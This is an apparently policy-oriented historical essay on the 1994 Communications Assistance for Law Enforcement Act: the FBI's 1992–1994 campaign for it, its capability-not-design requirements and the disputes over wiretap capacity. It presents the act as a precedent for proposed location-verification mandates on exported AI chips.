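# CALEA's wiretap mandate as a precedent for requiring governance features in chips

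## Wiretap law, telephone switches and the question about chips

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which Congress enacted on October 25, 1994, requires telephone companies in the United States to keep their networks able to isolate one customer's calls and deliver them to police or federal agents who have a court order. Telephone companies already had to help with wiretaps, but CALEA also required them and their equipment manufacturers to design for wiretapping. A bill before Congress since May 2025 would require a way to check where exported AI chips are. People drafting or evaluating such a bill can draw on three decades of experience with CALEA, which shaped the design of a commercial product to meet a government need.

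### How a tap worked, and what changed

For most of the twentieth century, a pair of copper wires ran from each customer's telephone to a nearby central office, where a switch connected that line to others. The wires carried the voice as a continuously varying ("analog") electrical signal, and anyone who attached a second receiver to them could hear the conversation. *Electronic Surveillance in a Digital Age* (1995), a technical study for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, describes how police with a court order fixed alligator clips to the wire terminals and listened. AT&T set the standards for most of the national network, so a technique that worked in one city worked in the next.

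Officers hardly needed the phone company's help, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, recalled in American City & County's *How Do The Feds Tap Phone Lines?* (2006). Still, AT&T's local companies frequently leased private wiretap lines to police, almost always off the record, according to the National Endowment for the Humanities. The police and the local monopoly sorted out any technical problems between themselves. In the House Judiciary Committee's *Telecommunications Carrier Assistance to the Government* (1994), the report on the bill that became CALEA, members of Congress acknowledged the drawback that neither the public nor the legislature knew what the two had agreed.

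The break-up of AT&T in 1984 ended the single set of standards, and the equipment was changing too. A digital switch is in effect a computer that handles speech as a stream of numbers and makes its connections in software. Nearly half of the major telephone companies' switches were digital in 1989, and 80 percent were by 1993. High-capacity lines interleaved many calls on one wire, giving each a small slice of time, so a simple clip no longer picked up one continuous conversation. Local companies also expanded their optical fiber, which has no copper to clip, from about 17,000 miles in 1985 to more than 225,000 in 1993.

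Call forwarding also defeated the clip. The switch sends each incoming call straight to the new number, so the conversation never reaches the wires to the customer's house, where the officer is listening. With speed dialing, the customer presses one or two digits and the switch looks up the full number, so the tones on the line no longer show whom the customer called.

Cellular telephones had no pair of wires to tap, so a tap had to go in at the mobile company's switch, which could handle only a limited number of intercepts at once. A suspect who drove out of the company's territory could also carry the call onto another company's network. When the FBI collected cases of obstructed surveillance in 1994, limited capacity at cellular switches was the most common complaint, accounting for 54 of the 183 cases.

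People at the time called this the "digital telephony" problem, but the House Judiciary Committee thought the name too narrow because call forwarding had long existed on analog networks and cellular service ran in both analog and digital form. In each of the troublesome services, the place where one person's calls could be separated from everybody else's had moved from a wire that an officer could find to software that only the telephone company could operate. *Electronic Surveillance* (1994), August testimony by Congress's investigators at the GAO, reported that agencies could still carry out most court-approved wiretaps, though some investigations had run late and agencies had chosen not to pursue some orders.

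### Content and call-identifying information

American law treats what people say on the telephone differently from the data used to connect the call, and CALEA covers both. Suppose a suspect dials a shop that has forwarded its line to an answering service, where a recording asks for an extension. The suspect keys in four digits, an employee picks up, and the two talk for three minutes.

*The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006), a report by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, defines content as the substance or meaning of a communication. The content of this call is the conversation, and collecting it takes a wiretap. Call-identifying information is the dialing and signaling data that shows a communication's origin, direction, destination or termination. Here it consists of the phone numbers of the suspect, the shop and the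 answering service.

Two older devices collect data of this sort without recording speech. A pen register on the suspect's line captures the numbers of outgoing calls, here the shop's. A trap and trace device on the shop's line captures the numbers of incoming calls, here the suspect's. These devices account for the vast majority of surveillance attempts, according to the FBI's official guide to the law, *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA)*. Neither would necessarily capture the answering service's number, because the forwarding happens inside the shop's switch, so investigators need data from the carrier to get it.

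The four digits are harder to classify. They travel as the same kind of tones that dialed the shop, but they operate the answering service's own machine and do nothing to route the call through the telephone network. The House Judiciary Committee wrote that such tones were not call-identifying information. The FBI's May 1995 list of requirements, which the Office of Technology Assessment summarized, included them anyway. Digits that a caller keys in after the call connects might be an extension, but they might also be an account number or a password, and the police need less evidence to obtain dialed numbers than to intercept a conversation.

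### Permission to tap and the means to do it

Legal permission to wiretap comes from statutes older than CALEA. In 1967 the Supreme Court reversed a position it had held since 1928 and ruled that the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches, applies when the government intercepts telephone conversations. The next year Congress passed the wiretap statute, Title III of the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act, which outlawed private wiretapping and set out how police could get a judge's approval. A senior Justice Department official must approve a federal application before it goes to court. The application must show probable cause that someone is committing a serious crime listed in the statute, and must show that ordinary methods would fail or be too dangerous. An order normally lasts 30 days, and agents must record as little as possible of unrelated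 conversations.

Using a pen register or a trap and trace device also requires a court order, but with a lower burden of proof, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act governs intelligence and terrorism cases.

As first enacted, Title III did not specify what a telephone company had to do to help with a wiretap. Soon after it took effect, the FBI asked a local company for leased lines and connections to carry out an authorized tap. The company refused, and in 1970 a federal appeals court held that the statute gave no power to compel it. Within two months Congress added a duty to furnish "all information, facilities, and technical assistance necessary" for the interception. The Supreme Court read that duty broadly in 1977. But a company could give all the help its equipment allowed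 and still be unable to isolate a forwarded call, and no court ever decided whether companies had to design equipment that could do so.

CALEA closed that gap by requiring carriers to be able to isolate a target's communications and call-identifying information, and to deliver both to the government discreetly. It does not specify whom the government may tap, or on what evidence. The House Judiciary Committee wrote that the bill "will not expand" existing wiretap authority, and the Congressional Research Service found that industry, privacy groups and law enforcement all agreed this was the intention.

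The legal authority to wiretap and the technical ability to do it do not always go together. Congress left e-mail providers out of CALEA, so they do not have to design their systems for interception, but a judge can still order a tap on one, and the provider must cooperate as best it can. A telephone company with intercept software on every switch still needs lawful authorization to use it. Even then, a company employee has to activate the tap; the police cannot do so from outside.

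The distinction between building a surveillance capability and authorizing its use is clear in principle but less clear in an engineering standard. Privacy groups later objected to technical features that would report which cell site was handling a suspect's mobile phone, arguing that by building them in, the industry would give police more than the law entitled them to. Police would still need legal authority to use such features, but the features built into the network determine what surveillance is available for a court to authorize.

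### Who runs the system

Congress made the Attorney General the representative of all law enforcement, responsible for consulting the industry, estimating how many simultaneous intercepts each area needs, and reimbursing carriers for some of their costs. On February 24, 1995, the Attorney General delegated management of CALEA to the FBI, which set up a dedicated section for it. The FBI, a leading user of wiretaps, thus became the program's administrator for state and local police as well as itself.

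The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates telephone and radio services. Under CALEA, it decides which companies count as carriers, rules on requests for more time, and writes the technical requirements if someone successfully challenges the industry's own. It also sets rules for how carriers supervise employees who handle intercepts.

CALEA places the legal duty to have wiretap capability on carriers, the companies that transmit or switch communications for the public for hire. Some carriers pay an outside firm, known as a trusted third party, to manage intercepts. Manufacturers of switches and other network equipment must make the necessary features available to carriers at a reasonable charge. In the mid-1990s, the United States had more than 20,000 landline switches and about 1,100 cellular switches. Four manufacturers, AT&T, Ericsson, Northern Telecom and Siemens Stromberg-Carlson,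 made most of the electronic ones. Much of CALEA's engineering therefore fell to a few firms, even though the carriers were responsible for the result.

The Justice Department's Inspector General, an internal watchdog, audits the program and reports to Congress every two years on which equipment complies, what the government has paid and what the remaining work will cost. The 1994 Act originally assigned the cost reports to the General Accounting Office, Congress's own auditor.

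### The question about chips

A chip governance feature is a function in an AI chip, or in the firmware or software that runs on it, that lets someone verify or restrict where the chip is or what its owner does with it. Congress is considering a bill that would require one such feature, location verification. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, favors a version in which the chip exchanges signals with servers at known places. Because no signal travels faster than light, a fast enough reply shows that the chip cannot be far away. A more forceful feature would stop an unlicensed chip from starting up, and Representative Bill Foster told Reuters in May 2025 that he wanted regulators to require it. American export controls are meant to keep the most advanced AI chips from adversaries, above all China, but *Tracking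 AI Chips* calls it indisputable that some get there anyway, though nobody knows how many. An export license governs a sale, and chips can be smuggled long afterwards, so officials would like the hardware to help them detect smuggling. Whether a law could require this depends partly on engineering. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster says that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them. *Tracking AI Chips* expects a feasible but not trivial cost and serious limits on what the checks would catch. The remaining questions are legal and institutional: who must build the feature,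 who writes the specification, who pays, and who keeps others from misusing it.

### Dates, 1994 to 2026

- **October 25, 1994.** Congress enacts CALEA and gives carriers four years to comply.
- **February 24, 1995.** The Attorney General hands the management of the law to the FBI.
- **December 1997.** The Telecommunications Industry Association adopts the J-Standard, an industry specification for intercept equipment, over the objections of law enforcement.
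- **March 1998.** The FBI petitions the FCC to add capabilities that the J-Standard lacks. Later that year the FCC postpones the October 1998 deadline to June 2000.
- **August 31, 1999.** The FCC adopts the J-Standard along with six of the extra capabilities.
- **June 30, 2002.** The last of the extended deadlines for carriers to upgrade their systems arrives.
- **March 2004.** The Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration ask the FCC to apply CALEA to broadband and to telephone calls over the internet.
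- **August 5, 2005.** The FCC agrees, for broadband companies that run their own facilities and for internet calling services that connect to the ordinary telephone network. A federal appeals court upholds the decision in June 2006.
- **May 14, 2007.** Those companies reach their compliance deadline.
- **January 2025.** The FCC rules that CALEA requires carriers to secure their networks against intruders. In November it withdraws the ruling.
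- **May 15, 2025.** Eight members of the House, from both parties, introduce the Chip Security Act, as told in Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).
- **March 2026.** The House Foreign Affairs Committee passes a version that would let the Commerce Department choose among location checks, inspections and other methods.
- **November 2026.** Negotiators consider the bill for the annual defense act. The final text was due in December, according to Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*.

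## Making the case for a mandate: the 1992 to 1994 fight with industry

The FBI first asked Congress for a wiretap mandate in March 1992. Its early drafts covered far more companies than CALEA does and gave the government far more control over them, and the FBI could point to few investigations that had been hindered. By the time Congress passed CALEA in October 1994, the FBI had a stronger case and the bill was much narrower.

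### The drafts of 1992

The first draft leaked, and the hackers' magazine Phrack reprinted news stories about it from that spring in *The Digital Telephony Proposal* (1992). According to those stories, the Justice Department wanted to attach the draft to a bill reauthorizing the FCC. The FCC would have written rules to keep telephone systems tappable, and the Attorney General could have closed the proceedings to the public. Reports of the timetable differ, but in the Washington Post's account the FCC would have had 120 days to write the rules and companies another 60 to comply. After that, no telephone company or private exchange could have used equipment that fell short, and violators would have faced penalties of $10,000 a day. Customers would have paid through higher telephone rates. The FBI expected the total cost to be tens of millions of dollars and guessed that it would add no more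 than 20 cents to a monthly bill, while Bell Atlantic, a regional telephone company, said its own customers might have to pay hundreds of millions.

The reception was hostile. AT&T said the plan would slow new services and raise prices. The Washington Post's editorial page compared it to making Detroit build only cars that the police could overtake, and USA Today complained that the FBI had avoided the committees that normally oversee it. On March 9 a group of companies, professors and civil-liberties organizations asked Senator Patrick Leahy, who chaired the Judiciary subcommittee on technology, to make sure the proposal did not advance before a public hearing. The signers included AT&T, Microsoft, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which defends civil liberties in computing. Dorothy Denning, a Georgetown University computer scientist,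 also signed, though by 1994 she was one of the bill's best-known defenders.

In May the FBI (1992) produced a new draft that removed the FCC from the scheme and put the Attorney General in charge, a change Banisar (1992) warned about in *May '92 Version of FBI Digital Telephony Proposal*. The draft applied to every provider of "electronic communication services" and every operator of a private branch exchange (PBX), the in-house switchboard of an office or hospital. Each would have had to isolate a target's communications as they happened, wherever the target went and whatever calling features the target used, and deliver them to a government monitoring site. Companies in the public telephone network would have had 18 months to comply, and everyone else three years. The Attorney General could exempt whole classes of operator or waive the rules for one company, with no criteria for either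 decision. The draft had no provision for who would pay.

To show need, the FBI described a single unnamed network whose limited capacity had forced agents since 1986 to choose which court orders to carry out. In July, the General Accounting Office's *Advanced Communications Technologies Pose Wiretapping Challenges* (1992) concluded that the FBI had not comprehensively analyzed the technical alternatives, and had identified neither the cost of the changes nor who would pay for them. The telephone companies also had some responsibility, because while they were developing the new technologies, their security officers, who dealt with the FBI, had not told the companies' engineers what wiretapping required.

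In September, 35 companies and groups, including IBM and the main telephone and equipment associations, published an analysis urging Congress to reject the proposal. Leahy (1992) put it into the Congressional Record in *Administration's Digital Telephony Proposal*. The coalition counted 856 court-approved wiretaps in 1991, against more than 138 million telephone lines, and suggested spending money on the lines that police actually needed to tap. It warned that criminals might exploit the built-in access and that foreign customers might refuse American equipment with a trap door. It also objected that the Attorney General could grant exemptions without any criteria, which would leave every operator of an office network or electronic mail service unsure whether the law applied to it.

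Much of the disagreement was about what the status quo was. The FBI said it wanted only to keep the surveillance ability that Congress had authorized in 1968. The coalition replied that the wiretap statutes applied to networks as they were, and that nobody had ever had to redesign a system or give up a technology because it made tapping harder. Both descriptions were accurate. Police had had easy access in practice, but no law had guaranteed it.

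The FBI's first draft still had no sponsor in April. Leahy accepted that the police had a real problem, but he told the Senate that Congress could not settle such complex questions in the last days of the session. Congress adjourned without acting on the proposal.

### Counting the frustrated wiretaps

On March 18, 1994, before anyone had introduced a new bill, Louis Freeh, who had become the FBI's director in 1993, testified at a joint House and Senate hearing. He said an informal survey of federal, state and local agencies had found 91 cases in which technology kept investigators from fully carrying out a court order. A third involved cellular systems, and nearly another third involved features such as call forwarding and speed dialing. He said in testimony that without a new law, the ability of the police to protect the public would be "gravely eroded" (Reuter report, cited in Ferguson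 1994).

Some people still doubted that there was a problem, so the FBI went back to the agencies and in April produced the list of 183 cases, including the original 91. The House Judiciary Committee listed the 54 that arose from limited capacity at cellular switches, 33 in which investigators could not capture the dialed digits at the same time as the conversation, 20 involving speed dialing, voice dialing or call waiting, 12 involving voice mail, and 10 involving call forwarding. The FBI gave the subcommittees the details on the understanding that they would not release them.

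That secrecy became the critics' best argument. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group founded that year, had requested the survey under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued for it. *Special Issue on the Digital Telephony Bill* (Weinstein, Denning and Rotenberg, 1994) carried an online debate that October, moderated by Lauren Weinstein, between Denning, who supported the bill, and EPIC's Marc Rotenberg, who opposed it. Rotenberg reported that the FBI had asked for five years to release a document of about 20 pages. He said a federal judge had just ordered the FBI to release it within 30 days, a deadline that fell after the bill was enacted.

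Critics also questioned what the number measured. At a second joint hearing, on August 11, Representative Don Edwards, a former FBI agent who was sponsoring the House bill, pressed Freeh on the 183 cases. Freeh acknowledged that many involved pen registers and not wiretaps, according to the EFF's *Summary of 8/11 DT Hearing*, circulated by Farber (1994). The total was also small relative to the amount of surveillance. In 1992 the coalition had put pen register orders at under 7,000 a year nationally, so with the 856 wiretaps there were fewer than 8,000 orders a year. The 183 problems came from several years, but even if they had all occurred in one, they would have affected roughly 2 percent of that year's orders. More than a quarter of the cases were shortages of cellular capacity, which more equipment could relieve without any redesign of the network.

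The informal survey also probably missed some cases, and it excluded orders that agencies never sought because they already knew the company could not comply. Denning cited Freeh's testimony in March that one federal agency had not pursued 25 orders because a particular cellular company could not have carried them out. Rotenberg's statistic that wiretaps led to only about 2,000 of the 14 million arrests in 1991 is weaker than it looks, because police use wiretaps in a small number of long investigations, not for routine arrests. His breakdown of the 856 wiretap orders is more informative. Supporters of the bill talked a great deal about terrorism, but 536 of the orders were for drug investigations and five were for kidnappings.

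The most useful evidence for the sponsors came from people with less at stake than the FBI. Hazel Edwards of the GAO, who testified on August 11, had interviewed telephone companies and manufacturers as well as police. Industry representatives told her staff that some current and imminent services would be difficult to tap, although no court order for them had yet arrived. She could not describe the technical problems in public because those details were classified. Leahy asked Roy Neel, president of the United States Telephone Association and the telephone industry's chief spokesman on the issue, whether the police would soon lose much of their ability to wiretap. Neel answered that "in a number of cases with new enhanced services, that is probably true."

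The public record therefore contained fairly good evidence that the problem would grow but only thin evidence that it was already serious, and Congress acted mainly on the expectation that it would grow.

A future problem might still have been solved voluntarily. Telephone companies and the FBI had been meeting for two years in a joint technical committee. Its chairman, a vice president of one of the regional telephone companies, wrote in March 1994 that the committee now recognized the problems and could start on solutions. But Denning wrote that only a handful of the roughly 2,000 companies the bill would affect had taken part. The House Judiciary Committee concluded that a statute was necessary because participation was voluntary and nobody could enforce the joint committee's recommendations.

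### What the industry and the EFF wanted changed

Edwards and Leahy introduced their bill on August 9, two days before the second hearing. Neel argued that carriers were already cooperating and that the case for any law rested on classified figures. Both chairmen sided with Freeh on the need for a law, so most of the argument was about its terms.

Neel wanted the mandate to cover more networks. The bill applied to his members, which ranged from the regional companies to firms with fewer than 100 subscribers, but not to private networks or online services. He said customers might move to those networks because they would be cheaper to run and harder to tap, and criminals might follow. Jerry Berman, the EFF's policy director, defended the exemptions. He argued that online traffic still had to travel over a telephone company's lines, where the police could tap it. Freeh conceded that the exemptions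 might leave some areas open to criminals and said he expected Congress to return to the matter if they did.

Cost took up more of the hearing than anything else. The bill authorized $500 million to help carriers adapt, but they feared their duties would continue after the money ran out. When Leahy pressed him, Freeh said a judge would be unlikely to force compliance when a lack of funds made it impossible. Thomas Wheeler, president of the Cellular Telecommunications Industry Association, was not reassured, because carriers did not want to depend on winning in court. Berman saw making the government pay as a protection for privacy, because he thought it would order more surveillance capacity than it needed if it did not have to pay.

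AT&T, MCI and the Telecommunications Industry Association, which represented equipment makers, sent written statements to the two joint hearings. The association then testified in person on September 13, at a House telecommunications subcommittee hearing on funding. EFF's *House Telecommunications Subcommittee Considers Digital Telephony Proposal* (1994) reports that the association's vice president, Daniel Bart, doubted that any law was needed and argued, with Neel and Wheeler, that making the industry pay would slow innovation. The FBI expected future costs to be minimal because engineers would design the feature in from the start. The companies answered that nobody could price a feature for equipment that had not yet been designed. They estimated that upgrades alone would cost five to ten times the authorized sum.

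No one at the time could settle that dispute. The GAO testified that industry estimates for upgrading a switch ranged from $15,000 to about $100,000. At those prices, upgrading every landline switch in the country would have cost roughly $300 million to $2 billion. The Congressional Budget Office, in the estimate attached to the House report, projected spending of $25 million, $100 million and $375 million over the first three years and about $100 million in each of the next two. The first three figures add up to the $500 million in the bill, which the office assumed Congress would appropriate and the government would spend, so they were not an independent estimate of the cost. The office called the later figures very uncertain.

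### Why some groups bargained and others refused

The EFF and the ACLU opposed the FBI together in 1992, but in 1994 the EFF helped negotiate the bill while the ACLU, EPIC and several smaller groups asked Congress to drop it.

The EFF still doubted the need for a law, but it was getting a lot in return. At the time, investigators could use a subpoena, which no judge had to approve, to obtain logs of whom a person e-mailed. The bill would require a court order based on specific facts suggesting that the records mattered to an investigation. It would also bar police from using a pen register order to track a caller's location, let privacy groups challenge technical standards before the FCC, and leave online services outside the mandate. The sponsors were two of the EFF's natural allies in Congress, and both had decided that some law was necessary. The EFF could influence the bill's contents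 but probably had little chance of stopping it.

EPIC objected to the mandate in principle, so no list of safeguards would have satisfied it. In *EPIC Statement on FBI Wiretap Bill*, Banisar (1994) argued that a warrant entitles the police to search but has never guaranteed that the search will succeed, and that the bill would for the first time require communication systems to be built for interception. He expected the same reasoning to spread to every new information technology, and perhaps to lead to a ban on encryption that the government could not read. Rotenberg wanted Congress to wait a year and look at cheaper alternatives. He complained that the "privacy community" had been shut out while others wrote the bill, which was a fair description of EPIC's position but not the EFF's.

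Denning replied that defeating the bill would not leave people with more privacy. Police who could not tap a telephone might plant a microphone in the house or send in an undercover agent, and either could be more intrusive. Her reply answers the complaint about individual investigations better than the one about precedent. EPIC had some grounds for suspicion about precedent. MIT OpenCourseWare (2005) quotes a declassified top secret document that described the digital telephony proposal as a "beachhead we can exploit for the encryption fix." CALEA itself left customers free to encrypt, but some officials had evidently hoped it would lead to restrictions on encryption.

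### What each side gained

The House Judiciary Committee approved an amended bill on September 29, 1994. In additional views printed with the committee's report, Edwards and Representative Rick Boucher warned that the bill could still leave the telephone industry with a significant share of the costs. They described a compromise that the FBI, the United States Telephone Association, the EFF and a wider coalition of privacy and industry groups had accepted in principle. The government would pay to adapt existing switches, manufacturers would design the capability into new ones, and the FCC would decide in public who paid if the new designs proved expensive. One aim was to prevent "goldplating," meaning police asking for unnecessary upgrades or companies charging the government for improvements they wanted anyway. The Act adopted the core of this plan.

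| | FBI draft, May 1992 | House committee bill, September 1994 | CALEA as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | All providers of electronic communication services and all PBX operators | Telephone and other common carriers | Same |
| Who grants exceptions | The Attorney General, without stated criteria | The bill itself exempts information services and private networks | The Act does the same, and the FCC can exempt further classes of carrier |
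| Who sets the technical standard | Nobody named | Industry, with appeal to the FCC | Same |
| Time to comply | 18 months or three years | Four years, with extensions of up to two | Same |
| Who pays for existing equipment | Not stated | The government, or the equipment counts as compliant | Same, for equipment in place by January 1, 1995 |
| Who decides whether newer equipment can reasonably comply | Not addressed | A court, if the government seeks to enforce | The FCC, if a carrier or other interested party asks |
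| Maximum penalty | $10,000 a day | $10,000 a day, after a court order | Same |

The FBI kept what it wanted most, a legal duty on carriers to build in wiretap capability and on manufacturers to supply it. It gave up coverage of office switchboards and computer networks, and the Attorney General lost the power to decide who was exempt. Carriers got money, time and the first chance to write the standard, but Neel did not get the wider coverage he asked for.

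The FBI also lost its proposed veto over new services. The March 1992 draft would have barred equipment from the network if the police could not tap it. The committee called its own bill the "exact opposite." Under that bill, a carrier could introduce a service that the police could not tap if no available technology could reasonably make it tappable, and no law enforcement agency could dictate the service's design.

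## Choosing what to require: a capability, not a design

Once Congress had decided that carriers must keep their networks open to lawful wiretaps, it had to choose how to word the requirement. Such a mandate can specify a design, for example by requiring every switch to have a certain port that sends certain messages in a certain format. It can specify a result and leave the engineering to the company. Or it can ban any product that doesn't provide the result, as the FBI's draft of March 1992 would have done.

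In CALEA, Congress required a result and denied law enforcement the power to dictate designs or ban products that don't achieve it. Compliance with a design rule is easy to check, but whoever writes the rule has to know the equipment well and update the rule when the equipment changes. Requiring a result and banning products without it call for much the same engineering, but they differ when nobody yet knows how to do that engineering. A ban then delays the new service, whereas a duty to achieve the result lets the service start, though the police may be unable to tap it for a while.

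### Four capabilities and one call

Section 103(a) of the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994) lists four things that a carrier's equipment must be able to do. Suppose the police have a wiretap order for the shop in the earlier example, which has forwarded its line to an answering service. When a customer dials the shop, the switch forwards the call to the answering service, where someone picks up.

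The carrier must be able to isolate this conversation, "to the exclusion of any other communications," and let the police intercept it as it happens. The wires to the shop carry nothing during the call, so the carrier has to find it somewhere else, most likely in the switch. The carrier must not hand over calls that the answering service takes for other clients. The duty covers only what the carrier carries within its service area. The House Judiciary Committee explained that if the network sends a forwarded call straight to a different company, the shop's carrier need only make sure the police can find out which company has it. The final Act kept that duty only for mobile carriers.

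The carrier must also be able to isolate the call-identifying information, here the numbers of the customer, the shop and the answering service. It must supply them before, during or immediately after the call, in a way that lets the police match them to the right conversation. The duty covers only information "reasonably available to the carrier," and the committee added that a carrier need not modify its system to obtain more. The bar on using a pen register order to track a caller applies here too, except to the extent that the telephone number itself reveals a location.

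The carrier must also be able to deliver the conversation and the numbers in a format that the police can send, over lines they have obtained, to a place away from the carrier's premises. It does not have to interpret them. If the carrier intercepts a call in digital form, it can hand over the digital signal, and the police must work out whether it is speech, a fax or data. In an emergency, the carrier may let officers listen on its premises if there is no other way.

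Finally, the carrier must do all this without disrupting the forwarding or letting the shop or its customer notice. It must protect both the privacy of calls that the order does not cover and information about the wiretap itself.

The committee intended these requirements to be "both a floor and a ceiling." Freeh had testified that the bill would give the police no more and no less access than before, and the committee told industry, law enforcement and the FCC to interpret the requirements narrowly. But the Act does not define "expeditiously," "unobtrusively" or "reasonably available." Congress left it to an industry standard to turn those words into the numbers and message formats that engineers need.

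### What law enforcement may not dictate

Section 103(b)(1) does not let any law enforcement agency require a specific design of equipment, facilities, services, features or system configurations, or prohibit a company from adopting any equipment, facility, service or feature. The limit protects carriers, manufacturers and the firms that supply carriers with support services. The committee's version covered only features, services and system configurations, and the final text added equipment and facilities.

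This lets a carrier choose how to comply. According to the committee, not every component of a network has to be tappable, as long as the police can intercept each communication at some point. A carrier could put the interception function in its switches or in separate equipment, and buy it from any supplier. It could also launch a service without asking the FBI, even if there was no technical standard for tapping it.

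The carrier still has to comply. A company may launch a service before a standard exists, but under the same provision, the lack of a standard does not excuse it from the four capabilities. It could therefore have to give the police a solution that nobody had yet designed. The design ban restrains only law enforcement agencies, not the courts or the FCC. A court can order a carrier to comply, and the committee thought a court could even bar a technology if the police had no other reasonable means of interception and compliance was reasonably achievable.

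A ban on dictating design also offers less protection as the required result becomes more precise. In *Testimony of Roy Neel* (1997), Neel told a House subcommittee that, despite the ban, the FBI's management of the program "effectively is requiring specific designs." One of his examples was a request that switches deliver certain information within half a second, which he said was faster than many of them could manage. The request leaves the method open, but in practice it requires carriers with slower switches to redesign them. Neel represented the companies that would have had to do this work, but his example does show how an exact performance requirement can limit the choice of design.

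### SBC and the Siemens solution

SBC, a large regional telephone company, cited the design ban when it asked the FCC for more time to install Plan C, an intercept solution for its Siemens switches. It did not want to install Plan C by the deadline of June 30, 2002. In its petition, quoted in a 2006 audit by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, SBC said it expected the FBI to claim that there was no technical reason to refuse Plan C. It understood that the FBI had based this view on tests with a small rural carrier, whose network, staff and security concerns were very different from its own. SBC argued that CALEA forbids any agency to dictate its network architecture, and that forcing Plan C on it "would amount to exactly that."

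SBC's reading of the statute was weak. Every way of complying is some particular design, so if the ban let a carrier turn down any particular product, no carrier would ever have to comply. The ban lets a carrier choose another method, but the carrier still has to comply. SBC had a better argument that did not depend on the ban. The FCC could grant an extension if compliance was not reasonably achievable with the technology available in time, and SBC said it had worked on the Siemens solution for more than a year and that significant issues remained untested.

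The complaint had some force as a description of SBC's position, though. A company that owns Siemens switches probably cannot buy the software for them from another supplier, so it may have only one product to choose from. Carriers also told the auditors that manufacturers had previously supplied flawed solutions, which a carrier then had to fix at significant expense. Large carriers had good reason to want proper tests before changing the software that connects their customers' calls.

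The FBI told SBC, Verizon and BellSouth that it would not support their requests for extensions, because they had refused to accommodate its high-priority surveillance needs, but it did not take them to court. By March 2006, the FBI had not filed any enforcement actions under CALEA, so no judge had needed to decide in an enforcement case whether insisting on the only available product amounts to dictating a design.

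### How many taps at once

A switch that can isolate a single call may still be of little use to the police if it can isolate only a few at a time. Police ran into this problem with mobile phones in the early 1990s, when each tap used up one of the cellular switch's few maintenance ports. Section 104 of CALEA therefore sets a separate capacity requirement, for which the government has to specify the number of simultaneous taps.

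The Attorney General had a year to publish two estimates. "Actual" capacity is the number of wiretaps, pen registers and trap and trace devices that agencies might use simultaneously four years after enactment. "Maximum" capacity is the higher number to which a carrier must be able to expand quickly. Carriers then had at least three years to comply, and each had to tell the Attorney General which of its systems fell short. The law treated those systems as compliant until the government agreed to pay for an expansion. According to EPIC's *FBI Report on Wiretap Capacity* (1996), this was the first time law enforcement had to publish its capacity demands and face public scrutiny of them.

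The FBI, acting for the Attorney General, published its first proposal in the Federal Register (1995) on October 16, 1995. The proposal expressed the numbers as percentages of "engineered capacity," the largest number of subscribers that a piece of equipment can serve.

| Area | Actual | Maximum | Switch built for 50,000 subscribers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category I: a few of the most densely populated areas | 0.5% | 1% | 250 intercepts, expandable to 500 |
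| Category II: other dense areas and some suburbs | 0.25% | 0.5% | 125, expandable to 250 |
| Category III: everywhere else | 0.05% | 0.25% | 25, expandable to 125 |

The FBI chose percentages so that the requirement would adjust as carriers gained or lost subscribers. Many readers took them as a plan for far more wiretapping. The FBI denied this, but the alarm was understandable. Even the lowest percentage, applied to the 138 million telephone lines that the industry coalition had counted in 1992, comes to 69,000 simultaneous intercepts, when there were fewer than 8,000 surveillance orders in a whole year. The two totals are not directly comparable, because one order can cover several lines and every switch needs spare capacity in case the next investigation is there.

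The numbers for single switches are harder to defend. The FBI had surveyed actual surveillance between January 1993 and March 1995. According to RCR Wireless' *FBI Offers CTIA Digital Wiretap Implementation Requirements* (1996), the most intercepts on one switch at one time was 220. The FBI considered that figure unusually high and used the next highest, 120, as its benchmark for Category I. A Category I switch built for 50,000 subscribers would have needed room for 250, more than the busiest switch in the survey had handled. Because the requirement was a percentage, it grew with the size of the switch, whether or not there was more crime to investigate.

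The FBI (1996) defended its method to Congress as rigorous and warned that too low an estimate would endanger the public, but it dropped the percentages in a second notice in January 1997. Neel still objected that both versions demanded far more capacity than past surveillance justified. He also said neither gave carriers enough technical detail, such as how many taps would capture conversations and how many would record only phone numbers. Carriers did not want the FBI to design their networks, but they needed more information from it to size their equipment.

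The final notice appeared on March 12, 1998, more than two years late. The FBI had used its survey to count how many surveillances were under way on the same day in each county for landline carriers and each license area for mobile carriers, then multiplied the count by a growth factor. For New York, New York, a historical count of 318 became a requirement of 401, and for rural Greene County, New York, a count of 2 became 3, according to the FBI's *Implementation of Section 104 of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006). Carriers could choose how to divide the capacity among their switches.

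Telephone companies sued, and in January 2002 a federal appeals court largely upheld the notice. It struck out the FBI's view that five business days was a reasonable time to expand toward the maximum. It also asked the FBI to explain better why it had counted two taps as simultaneous if they were in place on the same day, even if no two calls overlapped. The court wanted a better explanation, too, of why the FBI had given one total for each area without separating wiretaps from pen registers, which put less load on the network.

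The FBI's answer, in the Federal Register (2003), relied on the design ban. Some switches sent intercepted calls to the police over a high-capacity T1 line, which the carrier had to reserve for the whole surveillance, even while nobody was talking. Other switches dialed the police over an ordinary telephone line whenever the suspect made a call, and freed the equipment afterwards. If the FBI had set capacity by counting overlapping calls, the number would have suited carriers that dialed out, but carriers with reserved lines would have built too little. Since section 103(b)(1) prevented the FBI from telling carriers which method to use, it counted the phone lines under surveillance, which worked for both. A carrier that dialed out could use its own traffic records to estimate how many of those lines would be busy at once.

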